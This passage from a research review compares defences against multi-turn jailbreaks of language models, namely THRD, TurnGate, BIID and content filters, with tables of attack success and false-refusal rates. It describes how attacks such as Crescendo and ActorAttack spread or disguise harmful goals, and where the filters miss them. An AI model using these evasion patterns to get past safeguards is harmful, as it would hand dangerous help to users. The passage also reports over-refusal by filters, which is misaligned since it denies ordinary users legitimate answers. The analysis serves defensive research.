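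The comparison may also exaggerate how useful the reply check is. Flagging a reply can only raise the risk score, so removing the check makes the system more permissive. The researchers could have lowered the refusal threshold to compensate and then compared versions that refused equally many acceptable requests, but the published comparison gives only attack success.

With Qwen2.5, the complete system refused 12.4% of the safe but suspicious-looking questions in a test called XSTest, up from 9.6% for the model alone. With Llama 3, the refusal rate rose from 16.0% to 18.8%. Scores on general knowledge and arithmetic fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The three checks added about 15 seconds per turn for Qwen2.5 and 22 for Llama 3 on a single consumer graphics card, which is too slow for most chats.

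XSTest uses single questions, so it doesn't measure how permanent refusal affects longer conversations. If a defence wrongly refused 1% of ordinary messages, about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations would end early. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too strict for general use and warn that an attack designed specifically to beat THRD might do better. X-Teaming adjusts to the replies it receives, but it wasn't designed to beat THRD.

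### Blocking the reply that completes the harm

THRD lets a suspicious reply through and reacts on the next turn. TurnGate, the monitor in *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026), instead tries to stop the first reply that, together with the earlier ones, would give the user enough to cause harm. It reads the proposed reply along with the conversation before it.

If the homework tutor gives away a solution one line at a time, TurnGate should allow the first few lines, so that students who only want a hint can get one. It should then block the line that makes the rest obvious, because after seeing that line a student could finish the solution without help.

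To train and test the monitor, Shen and colleagues built a dataset of branching attacks, labelled with the first turn that enables harm. They paired the attacks with similar-looking harmless conversations, so a filter can't score well just by reacting to a sensitive subject. They report that TurnGate detects harmful intent much better than earlier defences, with few mistaken refusals, and that this holds for other subjects, attack methods and models.

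TurnGate has the same limit as the exchange classifiers described earlier. It accepts the pieces that come before the reply it blocks, so a re-entry filter that relied on its decisions would leave those pieces in the history.

### Inferring the user's intention from the reply

*Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs’ Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called BIID, which has one check before the model replies and one after. In the first, a language model infers the real purpose of the user's request and decides whether to refuse it. The second infers what intention could have led to the reply. If the tutor wrote a story about a cat crossing two rivers, the second check would have to guess that someone had asked for a coded solution.

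As defined by its formulas, BIID's first check takes only the current request as input, and its second takes only the reply. BIID is therefore a pair of single-message filters, although it was designed for conversations.

It still performed well. The table gives results for two open models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, and for recorded attacks by people. ActorAttack hides a goal behind questions about related people and things. GPT-4o was the judge.

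| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | With BIID | Llama-3.3-70B, no defence | With BIID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 23.0% | 2.0% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| ActorAttack | 47.0% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 0.0% |
| Recorded human attacks | 57.9% | 1.4% | 42.7% | 0.0% |

The 1.4% is two of 144 conversations. The human attacks came from MHJ, a collection assembled before BIID existed. People who could see how BIID responded might have found better approaches, and Tong and colleagues did not test attacks designed against it.

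They didn't remove the second check to measure its contribution either, but they did record which check caught each attack. The first check, on requests, caught most of the ActorAttack attempts. The second, on replies, mattered most for role-play attacks, which used a single message. In many Crescendo attempts, neither check flagged anything and the final reply was still safe. The low success rates of multi-turn attacks are therefore weak evidence for screening replies, because the check on requests may be mostly responsible for them.

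This is hard to reconcile with the THRD result, where removing the reply check made X-Teaming about ten times as successful. But the attacks were different, and so were the checks. THRD looks for replies that could help with later harm and carries a warning forward, while BIID has to recognise a harmful purpose in a single reply.

It's also unclear what BIID leaves in the history after a block. The paper uses the same symbol for the model's original reply and the reply that the defended system returns, so its definition of the history doesn't show which one is stored. If the application stores a refusal, BIID acts as a re-entry filter, but the tests can't separate the effect of filtering the history from the effect of blocking.

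Tong's team measured BIID's effect on ordinary use with AlpacaEval, which compares answers to everyday instructions, and found that replies kept most of their original quality. However, BIID needs up to two extra model calls on every turn.

### What happens when content filters are switched on

Many jailbreak studies attack a model with no filter, which overstates how often the attacks would work in a real application. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten attacks with filters on both the prompt and the reply. It used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic.

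TAP, an automated single-message attack, succeeded 98% of the time against Mistral-7B, an open model. The Llama Guard filter flagged the prompt, the reply or both in 92% of attempts, so TAP could have succeeded at most 8% of the time with the filter on.

The only multi-turn attack tested was Crescendo, run against GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o with GPT-4 as the judge. Without a filter, it succeeded against GPT-4o 43% of the time. The next table shows what six filters flagged, alongside their performance on plain requests.

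| Filter | Plain harmful requests flagged | Crescendo prompts flagged | Crescendo replies flagged | Crescendo attempts that passed both checks | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 76% | 10% | 23% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 95% | 11% | 4% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 46% | 17% | 48% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 97% | Not applicable | 3% | 12% |
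| OpenAI's o3 model | 99% | 98% | 39% | 1% | 14% |

PromptGuard flagged every attack, but it also flagged every harmless request, so it failed to tell them apart. Llama Guard did much better. It would have lowered Crescendo's success rate from 43% to at most 4%, while wrongly flagging 6% of harmless requests. Those requests were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so the false-positive rate should be lower on ordinary traffic.

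Nearly all of this protection comes from screening the prompts. Llama Guard flagged 11% of the replies, and some of those may not have been successful attacks, so if it had screened only replies, Crescendo would still have succeeded between 32% and 43% of the time. Llama Guard caught at most 11/43, or about 26%, of the replies in which the attack succeeded. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 91% for o3, but each o3 check cost about a cent.

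A re-entry filter that relied on Llama Guard would therefore have kept few of these replies out of the history. Llama Guard may have flagged so few partly because its policy allows some replies that GPT-4 counted as harmful. But it also classified the replies without the messages needed to understand them.

The high detection rates for prompts are puzzling because Crescendo spreads its goal over several harmless-looking messages, which should make its prompts harder to flag than plain requests. Yet the two columns nearly match for all six filters. The researchers conclude that the final harmful conversation remains detectable. Alternatively, the text they gave the filters may have stated the forbidden goal openly, which would make the result much less relevant to a real conversation.

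Gong's team got a very different result with the same attack, model and filter. Llama Guard lowered Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4o only from 81.8% to 71.1%. How each team applied the filter probably explains much of the gap. Xin and colleagues measured detection rates by applying filters to the prompts and replies of attacks aimed at the model alone. In the D-Judge study, attackers could revise a failed message and continue. If so, the 4% applies to attacks that don't adapt to the filter, and the 71.1% is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve.

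Xin and colleagues did not vary what the model read after a block, and none of their attacks adapted to the filters.

### Warnings, training and earlier checks

Other defences change what the model reads by adding text, or change how it replies in the first place.

*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) uses a moderator model that reads the conversation for hidden intent and warns the main model of the risk. The paper reports that this reduced attack success by 51.2%. A success rate of 60%, for example, would fall to about 29% if that is a relative reduction, or to about 9% if it means percentage points. The main model still sees the whole conversation. A warning may work as well as removing harmful replies from the history, and ordinary users wouldn't lose any replies, but comparing the two defences would require a test with a separate arm for each.

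*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) addresses precursor replies through training. The researchers identified the turns in successful attacks that had contributed most to the final jailbreak, then trained models on safer rewrites of the last, openly harmful turn and of the earlier turns that had set it up. Leaving the earlier turns out of training made the model easier to jailbreak, both over several turns and with a single message.

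This is some of the better evidence that precursor replies are worth correcting. But the researchers could identify these replies only because they knew how each attack ended, and a live filter doesn't have that information. Training may also have made the model refuse more firmly in general, which could explain why single-message attacks became less successful too.

*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) checks the user's intention, the context and the consistency of the conversation before it calls the model. If any check fails, the model writes nothing, so no harmful reply can re-enter the context. The paper also criticises THRD and TurnGate for reducing a whole conversation to a single score.

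Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector that summarises each turn and then compares the turns with each other (*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*). On 14,038 conversations, it had an F1 score of 0.94, about 0.07 higher than Claude Opus 4.7's, and half as many false positives. This suggests that a small model can be enough to screen long conversations. The score doesn't measure how often attacks would succeed with the detector running.

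*SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, points out that attackers can also spread a harmful goal across separate sessions. THRD's permanent refusal and TurnGate's running total both depend on having the relevant turns together.

### Tests of blocking and tests of a cleaned history

The D-Judge, THRD, BIID and content-filter studies compared complete defences, and the THRD study also tested its defence with components removed. Neither these studies nor Anthropic's red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++ compared two versions of a defence that differed only in what the model read after a block, as the display-only and re-entry arms of the five-arm test would. The closest tests of a cleaned history replaced, rewrote or masked a model's earlier replies, but none used a working filter against live attackers.

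| Study | What the researchers changed | Did it test blocking? | Did it test a cleaned history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, D-Judge | The wording of every reply | No, the content still reached the user | No, and the model may have read either version |
| Gong and colleagues, neural barrier function | Whether a filter tracked the conversation's state | Yes | No |
| Ma and colleagues, THRD | Refusals based partly on earlier replies | Yes | No, flagged replies stayed |
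| Shen and colleagues, TurnGate | Whether the reply that completes the harm is delivered | Yes | No, the earlier pieces count as acceptable |
| Tong and colleagues, BIID | Refusals before and after the model replies | Yes | Not separately from blocking |
| Xin and colleagues, content filters | Filters on prompts and replies | Yes | No |
| Li, Li and colleagues, replayed conversations | Earlier replies replaced with "Acknowledged" | No | Yes, but on ordinary tasks |
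| Weilnhammer's team, branched conversations | One concerning reply replaced with a safer one | No | Partly, because the simulated user read the new reply too |
| Bullwinkel's team, masked replies | Whether the final reply could draw on earlier ones | No | Partly, in five jailbreaks and without measuring refusals |
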